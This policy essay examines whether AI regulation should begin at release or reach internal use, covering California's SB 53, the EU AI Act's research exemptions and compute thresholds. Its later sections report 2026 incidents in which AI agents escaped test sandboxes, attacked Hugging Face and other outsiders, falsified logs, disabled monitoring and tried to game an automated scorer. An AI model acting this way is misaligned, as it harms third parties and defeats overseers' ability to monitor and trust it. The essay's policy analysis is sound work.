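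A government could ask those third parties to report. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have put obligations on providers of computing power as well as on developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked, used two thresholds that Caputo describes: 10^26 operations for a model, and a capacity of 10^20 operations a second for a data centre. The run would have met the model threshold, but the cluster in the first column peaks at about 3.2 × 10^19 operations a second, a third of the data-centre threshold, so the order's rule on data centres would not have covered the building.

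Caputo explains that this kind of tracking worked because developers improved models mainly by scaling up pretraining. Regulators could follow chips and energy to learn who was building what, and could roughly predict a model's abilities from the size of the run. He warned that this visibility would weaken if progress came from other sources, such as letting a model use more computing power on each answer. It has weakened to some extent, since post-training now takes a larger share of development work. Regulators can still identify the large developers by their large runs, but they can infer less from a run's size about what the model can do.

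The arithmetic does not show what the company does with the finished model. After training ends on 15 January, the same 32,000 chips could serve customers, train another model, or run many copies of the first one to do research on its successor. These uses draw similar amounts of power. Koonin's comparison with weather forecasting is unpersuasive about whether a known company has trained a very large model, but it holds for how the company then uses it. Outsiders can work out which companies to ask, but they can learn how a model is being used only from the company's records.

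### The circularity problem

A regulator needs legal authority to demand information, and Kwon and Casper identify a circular difficulty in establishing it. A regulator normally decides whether an activity falls under its authority, compels the relevant information, checks compliance and then enforces. With internal use, the facts that settle the first step are inside the company: how much computing it used in training, what the model can do, and whether staff are using it for real work. The regulator needs jurisdiction to compel the same facts it needs to establish jurisdiction. Once a product is on sale, much of this information is public and the difficulty largely disappears.

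Legislatures solve similar problems by requiring whoever holds the facts to come forward. A tax office does not need to know a person's income in advance, because the law requires everyone above a threshold to file a return. New York's registration rule works the same way for AI developers. A company knows whether it has used more than 10^26 operations, so it knows whether it has to register.

A filing duty works only if developers who don't file risk being caught. Tax offices get independent figures from employers and banks, and an AI regulator could get them from chip suppliers, cloud companies and utilities. A developer big enough for the American laws to cover would have trouble hiding from all of them for long. Relying on developers to report themselves is therefore a fairly minor problem for a law aimed at perhaps a dozen companies, though it is a serious one if the law tries to reach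 every capable model in the world.

The visibility problem is milder once the regulator knows the company, but it remains. Registration does not reveal a developer's internal models, and an official with the power to demand test results cannot ask about a model that nobody outside the company has heard of. A legislature could fix this by requiring companies to list each internal model above the threshold on a short form.

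The lack of a starting date can also be fixed, though with some loss of accuracy. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could begin when a model passes a set amount of inference compute, the computing used to run a model rather than train it. An auditor could then confirm the starting date for internal use from records. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that such a threshold might not track risk closely. A harmless customer-service assistant could pass it in a week, while a dangerous research agent stayed below it for months. Alternatively, duties could start when the model does consequential work or gains access to sensitive infrastructure. This fits the risk better but depends on what the company reports.

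### What the first year of SB 53 shows

SB 53, which requires information before release, has applied since 1 January 2026, almost a year. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to generate evidence, in which companies design and disclose their own risk management and public bodies check their claims. So far California has relied on companies' claims much more than it has checked them.

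#### Periodic summaries

The periodic summary of internal-use risk is the closest thing in the law to a regular view inside the company. California's deadline for it is flexible. The statute, as quoted on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which hosts the filing portal, requires a developer to send its summary every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. The duty also covers a summary of "any assessment", so a company that assessed nothing in a quarter could argue that it had nothing to summarise. An analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) observed that the bill sets no particular standards for developers' disclosures about catastrophic risk and only requires them to explain whether and how they manage it.

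Outsiders cannot judge how useful the summaries have been. The law, as reproduced by CounselStack, tells Cal OES to limit access to internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. This secrecy is reasonable, since a description of an unreleased model's weaknesses would interest thieves, but it also leaves people whose job is oversight in doubt. In August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law was meant to produce evidence for legislators, but after seven months it had not produced enough for her to tell whether companies were complying.

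#### Incident reports

The record on incident reports under SB 53 is clearer and worse. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES official, told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers a short list of severe outcomes and expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local reports that the law also did not cover later disclosures of unauthorised access by Anthropic's and Meta's systems.

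This failure came from the definition of an incident, not from early reporting itself, though a defender of the release trigger might blame the latter. OpenAI had the information and published much of it voluntarily, and a broader definition would have required it to tell the state. Newsom's expert panel recommended in November that California widen the definition and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

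Another weakness, which better drafting would not remove, is that a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. The reporting clock in SB 53 starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the regulator can learn from these reports only what the company knows. Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing, although OpenAI says it had detected irregular activity as early as May.

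The affair also complicates the claim that internal use leaves no public trace. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before anyone had named OpenAI. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident from May in which agents had hijacked a German website. Victims and journalists can therefore expose some internal failures, sometimes months later, but only when the system reaches someone outside the company. If an agent tampers with an experiment on the company's own servers, there is no outside victim to complain. KQED noted that other developers' silence did not prove that nothing similar had happened to them.

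Even when a company files an incident report, the public cannot obtain its contents through a records request, CalMatters (2025) reported. Legislators and the governor may receive the report, but with redactions for what companies call trade secrets. After a release, by contrast, a researcher who finds a flaw can publish it.

#### Whistleblowers

Incident reports also leave out ordinary operations, where a regulator would look for a trend. Employees see those operations every day, but California's whistleblower protections cover only those whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer who noticed an unreleased agent altering its own logs might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow coverage to late amendments. The governor's panel would also cover contractors and former employees.

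Former employees can have relevant knowledge. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that the job had included considering what happens when models learn to cheat their way through the infrastructure they run on. Herbert-Voss left partly because this was hard to defend against. What happened in July was close to that scenario.

Kwon and Casper are cautious about relying on insiders, who have to recognise a problem, understand its legal importance and risk their careers even with protection. Those are good reasons not to make whistleblowers the main source of information, but they are useful as a check on the other sources. A company that files a misleading summary has to trust every employee who knows the truth to stay silent, and broader protection makes their silence less likely.

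#### Resident inspectors

In some other industries, regulators have direct access to companies and don't have to depend on reports. Kwon and Casper note that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, keeps inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data. Koonin sees value in the continuous, confidential contact between bank examiners and banks.

An inspector at an AI company could start with the computing records, which, unlike the power meter, would show what the chips were used for. The governor's panel recommended that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. A company would classify its own work and might label automated research as routine testing. The total would be hard to fake, though, because the hours listed for training, customers and internal research must add up to the hours the chips provide. For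 the 32,000 chips in the earlier calculation, that is about 69 million chip-hours in 90 days. An inspector with access to the cluster's scheduling logs could sample the entries to check whether the labels were accurate.

The nuclear comparison fails when it comes to interpreting what inspectors find. A nuclear inspector knows which readings are dangerous, but there is no agreed limit on how much research an AI system may safely do by itself. For some years an AI inspector would mostly collect facts for others to interpret, though that would still give regulators more information than any of them has now.

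For the inquiry into the July attack, OpenAI gave inside access to researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, but limited what they could examine. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board, that about 700 had joined the attack, and that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. No outsider could have learned this from a released product. OpenAI confined the inquiry to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been or how well it had investigated. At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, so that the laboratories will keep working with them.

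The panel suggested that state officials, rather than companies, might assign evaluations to auditors. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed auditors would need sufficient access to the models and would give regulators unredacted findings. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they would test models at all stages of training, development and deployment. The legislature would have to enact these recommendations. Leathley's *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (2026) reports that Bauer-Kahan promised a comprehensive package of bills at an October hearing on SB 53's results. Inspectors now see only what the company chooses to show them, but they could evidently see a good deal of internal use if the law gave them a right of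 entry.

### Can a regulator enforce before release?

A regulator that learns of a problem in April still needs a way to act on it, and the defenders are right that control over market access is the most convenient one. But a regulator can also use that control to enforce duties that begin before release. Kwon and Casper list the option of restricting external release until a company shows that it has complied internally. In the earlier example, the neighbouring country could refuse the August release until the company had filed its summaries for February to July, even if the company had moved its laboratory abroad. A law that also covers internal use can therefore keep the main enforcement advantage of the release trigger.

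This leverage is slow, however. A threat to delay an August release may persuade the company to file its reports, but it does little to stop an agent attacking someone's server on 10 April. The government needs the power to order a halt, which California does not currently have over AI models. The governor's panel proposed an order that would take effect immediately, with judicial review afterward. Anthropic, in a letter to Newsom that Politico reported, preferred to give courts the authority to block dangerous systems. Either approach would depend on someone telling the state in time.

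Authorities can also enforce ordinary law once an AI system harms someone outside the company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack and in November sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. Members of Congress demanded key records from the company, but they could only ask, and they got little. The lawsuit came about four months after the attack, which is quick for litigation but far too slow to contain an agent.

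Koonin's warning that companies could relocate is a stronger argument against regulation by a single state than against federal regulation. It also applies more to model weights, which a company can copy abroad in seconds, than to 32,000 chips, their power supply and several hundred researchers. Those take much longer to move, and the government can enforce fines and court orders in the meantime.

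A regulator cannot use market access as leverage over a developer that is funded by investors and keeps its model for research. With no release to delay, the regulator would have to rely on penalties for breaking the rules on internal use, and the company may treat those penalties as a cost of doing business.

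## Do release triggers protect research, and would earlier rules harm it?

If regulatory duties begin at release, they don't apply to a model that a laboratory keeps for research. Defenders of the release trigger think this is often the right result, because most work inside an AI company or university department is experimental, and most experiments never become products. If duties began earlier, researchers would have to assess and document models they discard a week later. The burden would be heaviest for universities and open-source groups, which rarely have compliance staff.

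The burden on research depends on what the law requires. Suppose a company trains 300 variants of a model in a year and releases three of them, and each assessment takes 500 hours of staff time. The company would spend 1,500 hours a year under a release trigger, but 150,000 hours, the work of about 75 full-time employees, if it had to assess every variant. A quarterly summary of internal-use risk, like California's, would take 2,000 hours a year even if each summary took as long as a full assessment. The objection is therefore strong against a duty to assess each experiment but fairly weak against a periodic report that covers all of them. None of the laws and bills described so far requires a separate assessment of every experiment.

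Universities worry more about who would do the compliance work. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, argue that small research centres can't keep up with complex and changing rules, and that approvals and paperwork can make a research question out of date before the results arrive. They fear "compliance-driven research", in which scientists avoid sensitive subjects such as neurotechnology because the rules are hard to follow. They say the research provisions in the EU's data protection law were meant to give scientists flexibility but often gave them more bureaucracy, especially in health research. Hovy (2023), in *What does the EU AI Act mean for Research?*, accepts that documentation might make Europe less attractive to AI researchers but expects it to make their work more thorough. Both are opinion pieces, and neither measures how regulation affects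 research.

### The AI Act's two exemptions

The EU has tried hardest to write protection for research into law. Recital 25 of the EU AI Act says the Act should respect freedom of science and not undermine research and development. Freedom of science is also a right under Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which does not distinguish between academic and corporate research. Article 2 of the Act contains two exemptions that follow from this freedom.

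Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model from the AI Act until someone places it on the market or puts it into service. Other EU law still applies before then, and so does the AI Act if the developer tests the system in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check compliance. A hospital trial of a diagnostic tool would count, but an agent that escapes from a simulation and reaches a stranger's server probably would not, because nobody meant to test it there.

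The exemption in Article 2(8) adds less than it seems to, because the Act applies only once someone places a system on the market or puts it into service, so it would rarely reach earlier research anyway. Pistillo makes this point and concludes that the exemption is consistent with the Act's general scope, not an exception to it. He also notes that it is unsettled which stages the exemption covers, since "development" might include all of pretraining and post-training or only part of them.

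A developer also can't ignore the Act until release day. Under Recital 25, a system that comes out of exempt research must comply once someone sells it or puts it to use. A provider of a general-purpose model must then document how it trained the model and on what data, which is much easier if it kept records at the time. A company with lawyers will plan for this, but a university group that decides only at the end to publish its model may have to reconstruct the record. Bizzaro and Napolitano ask whether someone would have to check a finished model back to its origin, and think that would be impossible in practice.

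The exemption in Article 2(6) is narrower than the one in Article 2(8), but it continues after people start using the system, whereas the Article 2(8) exemption ends then. It covers systems and models, along with their output, whose "sole purpose" is scientific research and development. The developer must have built the system for research and must use it only for research. A laboratory that buys a commercial chatbot to sort its data does not qualify, since the seller built the chatbot for general use. The laboratory may have few duties as a user, but the Act still covers the chatbot.

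Recital 109 seems broader. It would exempt people who "develop or use" general-purpose models for scientific research from the duties on model providers, so either developing or using would be enough. Pistillo doubts that a court would accept this reading, because the recital would then override the article, which requires both.

In an article on the two exemptions, Michèle Finck, a law professor at the University of Tübingen, finds them ambiguous and hard to apply. According to the university, she concludes that they may not give researchers the safe space that legislators intended, and she calls for clearer guidance. If she is right, the exemptions could fail researchers even where a court would eventually rule in their favour, because a small laboratory can't easily wait for the ruling.

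### Is building the next commercial model scientific research?

The exemptions matter most where a company uses AI to develop better AI. The model in the earlier example enters internal use on 1 February and reaches customers on 1 August. In spring it might write code and run experiments for its successor, with the engineers working in Paris.

Article 2(8) covers the successor, which is still in development, but no longer covers the first model, which people are already using as a tool. Likewise, under Recital 25, any other AI system used to conduct research "should remain subject" to the Act unless it qualifies for the exemption in Article 2(6). The first model does not qualify because the company also plans to sell it, so research is not its sole purpose.

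The company could avoid this by building a separate research model that it never sells. Its case would then depend on whether work on the next commercial model counts as "scientific", a word the Act doesn't define. Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which suggests that a project to build the next product would not qualify.

Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU regulation on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research develops a product or scales up its manufacture, and may involve a pilot plant or full-scale production. Pistillo applies the same two criteria, scale and purpose, to AI. Most interpretability work would count as scientific, and so would research on "model organisms", which are models that researchers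 deliberately train to have a fault, such as deceptiveness, so that they can study it. Making better use of the company's chips or fixing weaknesses in its current products would be product-oriented.

He acknowledges that both criteria have weaknesses. Scale is a poor guide because some clearly scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous. Purpose can change, since a research system might devise a new way for networks to learn, with no product in mind, and the company might use it a year later as the basis of its next model. The company could also cite the EU's data protection law, whose preamble uses a broad definition of scientific research that includes technological development and privately funded work.

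Even so, a system whose job is to build the company's next commercial model is product-oriented in the ordinary sense, and a court that read Recital 25 would probably agree. Research with two uses is harder to classify. Pistillo also points out that Article 2(6), which refers to "AI systems or AI models", leaves open what happens when a developer puts a general-purpose model inside a system built only for research. If the system alone can qualify, a company could exploit this by putting its flagship model into a custom research tool and claiming the exemption for the tool.

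While the Act was still a draft, Liane Colonna, a law professor at Stockholm University, saw another way to exploit the exemption. According to Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), she argued that the draft ignored how often modern research joins universities, hospitals and companies in one project. This created opportunities for regulatory arbitrage, in which an organisation arranges its work so that a lighter rule applies. Gill-Pedro and Moberg (2024), in *YSEC Yearbook of Socio-Economic Constitutions 2023*, which includes her chapter, summarise her concern as private companies working with public institutions to gain exemptions meant for the public good. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct like this that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose, and lists the AI Act's scope as one of three places where companies might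 try it.

The words "sole purpose" limit the trick, since a company that wants a product from the project has a second purpose. But read strictly, they also exclude honest partnerships and much of the research that universities now do. A hospital and a software firm that build a tool together to study a disease may lose the exemption because the firm hopes to sell something like it later. Reading the words loosely enough to cover such partnerships would also let in companies that use the trick.

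### Researchers release things too

Defenders of the release trigger seldom mention that it can also burden academic researchers, who post model weights so that others can check their results and put demos online for people to try. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that adding a user interface to a model makes it an AI system, and that a demo on a website can count as one. Under a pure release trigger, a doctoral student who posts a demo may therefore have duties, while a company that uses a far more capable model in-house for a year has none.

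The student has some defences. "Making available" under the Act requires a commercial activity, and a university can argue that a free demo is not commercial. The Act also exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under its rules on prohibited practices and transparency. Article 2(6) is a less reliable defence. A 2023 paper by Philipp Hacker and colleagues argued that a public release probably no longer has research as its only purpose. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the Act's duties could apply to researchers in many more cases than they realise.

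TU/e's *Finding the balance between ethics and innovation in AI* describes how Eindhoven University of Technology went to the European Parliament in February 2023 to ask for a total research exemption. Its staff objected that the exemption in an earlier text fell away when research ended up in a product, which is "exactly the kind of research we do". They said that being subject to the same rules as a company would be "far too onerous". Moving all duties to release would not have helped them, because they were objecting to duties that begin when research reaches the market.

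Universities therefore need protection that depends on who they are, or on how large their models are, more than on when the duties start.

### How far are universities from the thresholds?

American laws provide that protection through size thresholds. The following rough estimates for three large models from universities and open research groups show how much room the thresholds leave. The estimates use the rule of thumb from the earlier discussion of training runs, six operations per parameter for each token of training text.

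| Model | Who trained it | Parameters and training text | Operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B (2022) | Tsinghua University and partners | 130 billion, about 0.4 trillion tokens | About 3 × 10^23 | 0.3% |
| BLOOM (2022) | BigScience, an open collaboration using a French public supercomputer | 176 billion, about 0.37 trillion tokens | About 4 × 10^23 | 0.4% |
| Apertus (2025) | EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre | 70 billion, about 15 trillion tokens | About 6 × 10^24 | 6% |

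Apertus is among the largest models that any university has documented. Few university departments could afford a training run at the threshold, which would cost about $140 million.

The heavier American duties also depend on money:

| Law or bill | Category | Revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in the previous year | No minimum |
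| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| FRONTIER Act | Large | Over $50 million in 36 months | At least $1 billion in 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large | Over $5 billion in 36 months | At least $10 billion in 36 months |

Every category also requires a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The revenue floors do little to protect universities. The University of California takes in tens of billions of dollars a year, so in California only the computing threshold keeps it from counting as a large developer. The FRONTIER Act's spending floor protects universities better, because none is likely to spend $1 billion on AI development in three years.

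European thresholds are much lower. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose from about 10^23 operations if it can generate text, images or video, and the Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25. All three models in the first table exceed 10^23, though the Act did not exist when two of them came out. The Apertus team published documentation for the AI Act along with its model, so a university can evidently produce it, at least with the support of a national supercomputing centre. The low thresholds make it plausible that early duties would burden academic science in Europe, but that claim is hard to sustain against SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act.

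### What academics said about SB 1047

The claim was more persuasive in 2024, when California's legislature was debating SB 1047, which would have imposed some duties before training began. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, opposed the bill in a Fortune article that August. She argued that developers would hold back if the law held them responsible for what others did with their models. She objected in particular to the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. She thought researchers would hesitate to build on a model they feared might disappear, and that academics would suffer most because they depend on models that others publish. Li also had a commercial interest as a founder of the startup World Labs. Faculty and students at the University of California signed a letter against the bill as well.

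Other academics supported the bill, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers. Its computing threshold was already 10^26 operations, so no university could expect to train a covered model soon. Li's more serious point was that a rule that applies only to Meta can still hurt a laboratory that builds on Meta's models.

After vetoing the bill, Newsom asked Li and two others to lead an expert group on frontier AI, and its June 2025 report informed SB 53. That law dropped the shutdown requirement and the duties before training, and reserved its heavier duties for companies with large revenues. New York's legislature protected research more directly. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 excluded accredited colleges and universities so far as they were doing academic research. The FRONTIER Act then added the spending floors.

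These changes answered much of the academic criticism while keeping duties on internal use, which suggests that a law can do both. But the emergency order that Newsom's new panel recommended in November 2026 revives one of Li's concerns, because it could stop a company from distributing a model that universities rely on, though it could not remove copies they had already downloaded.

### Harms that thresholds leave in place

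Fine-tuning is the most awkward case, because a university that could never train a frontier model can download one and modify it. The summary of the FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan counts "the original training run and any subsequent substantial modification" towards 10^26 operations. If a company publishes a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and a university substantially modifies it, the university could, on a literal reading, become a frontier developer. It would be in the lowest category, so it would not have to provide quarterly summaries, but it would have to publish a transparency report when it released the modified model and report critical safety incidents. A Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write criteria for a substantial modification, which could determine whether fine-tuning counts.

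The Commission's guidelines give an indicative threshold for fine-tuning, although Bizzaro and Napolitano complain that the EU has left it undefined. Whoever modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. For the model in the example, that would be 10^26 operations, far more than any university could run. An American rule of the same kind would remove most of the problem.

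Thresholds can also change. The FRONTIER Act would let the government raise its computing, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, but only Congress could lower them. The European Commission can raise or lower the systemic-risk threshold and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. A fixed threshold could gradually reach more research projects as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, a budget that paid for a run of Apertus's size in 2025 would pay for a 10^26 run about ten years later. A legislature would have time to adjust the threshold but might fail to do so.

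Collaboration is harder to protect. Academics who study the most advanced systems often need a company's permission and computing power. A company that had to account for internal use might give outsiders less access to unreleased models, or pass its paperwork on to them by contract. Under the FRONTIER Act, access given mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, which helps a little. There is no good evidence yet on whether SB 53 has made companies less willing to work with universities.

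### Laws that already reach the laboratory

Other fields have regulated research before sale for decades, and their experience is better evidence than predictions about AI.

American drug law leaves early discovery fairly free. A company can make a molecule and test it on animals without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before it gives the drug to people, it must file an investigational new drug application and generally wait 30 days, during which the agency can put the trial on hold. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, note that the regulator then sees the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company. They attribute most of the cost to the experiments the agency requires, and much less to its final decision. They doubt that the model would transfer easily to AI, because drug regulators usually know which harms to look for and which molecule they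 are regulating.

Drug regulation probably did slow innovation. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the American drug law of 1962 had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half. But the law both tightened control over trials and required companies to prove that a drug worked before selling it, so his figure doesn't isolate the effect of regulating research. A later comparison by Henry Grabowski and colleagues found that the productivity of drug research had fallen in Britain as well, though by less. Peltzman's estimate is also weak evidence about the effect of requiring only notification, because drug regulators can block a product.

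Chemicals law is less strict. Under the American Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it starts commercial manufacture of a new chemical. Small quantities for research are exempt, even if the research is meant to develop a product, provided a qualified person supervises the work and the company warns handlers of known risks. The EU distinguishes more strictly between kinds of research, as Pistillo's comparison showed, but a company doing product-oriented research can still avoid full registration for five years by notifying the chemicals agency. A rule on internal use could likewise let a company continue its work once it has told the regulator what it is doing. Economists have studied the effects of regulation on research much less for chemicals than for drugs.

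The EU has separate rules for genetically modified organisms in the laboratory and in the field. The directive on contained use requires a laboratory that works with modified micro-organisms to assess the risk and place the work in one of four classes. The laboratory can begin work in the safest class after notifying the authority of its first use of the premises, but it needs consent for work in the two most dangerous classes. A second directive requires consent for any deliberate release into the environment, including a research field trial, and further consent for sale.

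The two regimes seem to have had very different effects. Modified bacteria remained everyday tools in European laboratories, while applications for field trials of modified plants fell from roughly a hundred in 2009 to around a dozen a year by the mid-2010s. The consent rules may have contributed, but so did public hostility, activists' destruction of trial plots, and the poor prospects of selling a modified crop in Europe, which gave companies little reason to test one.

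All these laws give research more freedom as long as researchers keep it contained. The directive on contained use requires a laboratory to tell the authority immediately if an accident releases its organisms, whatever the experiment was for. California's SB 53 exempts safety evaluations even after the agents have broken out of the test, as OpenAI's did in July. Adding a condition like the directive's to SB 53 would not affect ordinary testing, but it would have required OpenAI to report the escape once it knew of it.

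## Are harms before release still speculative?

Lighter rules for contained research are based on the assumption that containment usually holds. Those who want AI duties to begin at release make a similar assumption. They argue that the law should respond to harm that has already happened, and that a model nobody outside the company can use cannot hurt anybody outside it. On this view, earlier duties would make companies pay to prevent a harm that nobody has seen.

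Opponents of SB 1047 often argued in 2024 that the harms it addressed were speculative. Mission Local reports that eight of California's representatives in Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", and that some technology executives called them "science fiction". When the site asked the signers about the letter this year, most declined to comment or did not reply. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna said he preferred federal regulation.

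The objection combines a factual claim, that outsiders are safe until release, with a view about how much evidence a legislature needs before it acts. The incidents of 2026 refute the factual claim, but they don't settle how much evidence is enough.

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* disputed the claim that harms before release are speculative. METR accepted that testing before release makes sense for cars and toys, where the main risk is to the customer, but argued that a company can endanger the public merely by holding a powerful AI model or using it internally. Thieves could steal the weights and do harm with them, or employees could misuse the model in secret. AI agents could also pursue goals that nobody intended, even during training, for example by sabotaging research or copying their own weights off the company's computers. METR added that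 the risk of theft is hard to undo, since a company that stops using a model still has weights to steal.

METR still thought that testing before release was probably necessary. It wanted companies to test earlier as well, monitor internal use, secure their weights and disclose how they manage these risks. But it cited no actual case of theft, insider misuse or runaway agents, so a sceptic could fairly have called these risks speculative at the time.

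### What happened in 2026

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face. In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI dates the main intrusion to 11–13 July, during an internal test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, also took part, but without the safeguards that customers get.

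The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level control of part of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to the tests, IBTimes UK reported in *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents also stored material in an account belonging to a user of an unnamed service and took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal.

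Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that many of them had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI says the attack did not improve their scores.

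METR's account deserves some caution in both directions. METR had warned of this kind of danger eighteen months earlier, so it had a stake in the finding. On the other hand, OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR also acknowledged that wanting companies to stay willing to invite outside investigators had affected its judgement calls on drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions.

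Outsiders were affected even earlier, during training. On 26 May, agents in a different research workload used Hugging Face users' credentials to set up a repository and a small application on the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July attack.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs reached real organisations, in three incidents, the earliest in April. In the most serious, the model Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these was at a security company, whose infrastructure the model then entered.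 In the third, an internal research model compromised one company's web application.

Anthropic had told the models in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding with an outside contractor. When signs appeared that the targets were real, Opus 4.7 carried on, Mythos 5 concluded that it was still in a simulation, and the research model stopped. Anthropic sees this as tentative evidence that newer models behave better, but three uncontrolled cases can't show much about a trend.

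California made further allegations in a lawsuit that its attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* may be describing the same episode when it mentions foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. The state also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run got out of its test environment and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours.

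According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, Bonta noted in the suit that OpenAI had reported in early October that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

The table lists the incidents by date.

| Date (2026) | Company and stage | Outsiders affected | How it ended | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
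| April to July | Anthropic, testing | Three organisations, and other systems that ran the malicious package | Anthropic halted its cyber tests on 23 July and began notifying victims on 27 July | Anthropic |
| May | OpenAI, training | Hugging Face and users whose credentials the agents used | OpenAI traced it in its later investigation | OpenAI |
| May | OpenAI, stage not reported | Operator of a German website | Reuters linked it to OpenAI in September | Mission Local |
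| June | OpenAI, development | Australian government websites | Allegation before the court | IBTimes UK |
| July | OpenAI, testing | Hugging Face, a Modal customer, a user of an unnamed service | OpenAI began stopping the tests by 20 July and later locked away the model | OpenAI |
| By September | Meta, stage not reported | Outside organisations' systems | Meta disclosed it | Mission Local |
| 20 September | OpenAI, training | Operator of an outside chatbot | Human reviewers stopped the run after about two hours; allegation before the court | IBTimes UK |
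| Reported in October | OpenAI, internal use | None known | OpenAI disclosed it | Scripps News |

The list is certainly incomplete. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control by the time of the suit but had told the state's investigators of more than 80. Not all of these were successful attacks, and the state has not yet proved its case. Still, a legislator who relied on OpenAI's public disclosures would have known of only about a third of the cases.

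### How much do the incidents prove?

They show that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it, even if the developer never plans to. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler said they established that the risk was "no longer hypothetical", but did not establish an industry pattern.

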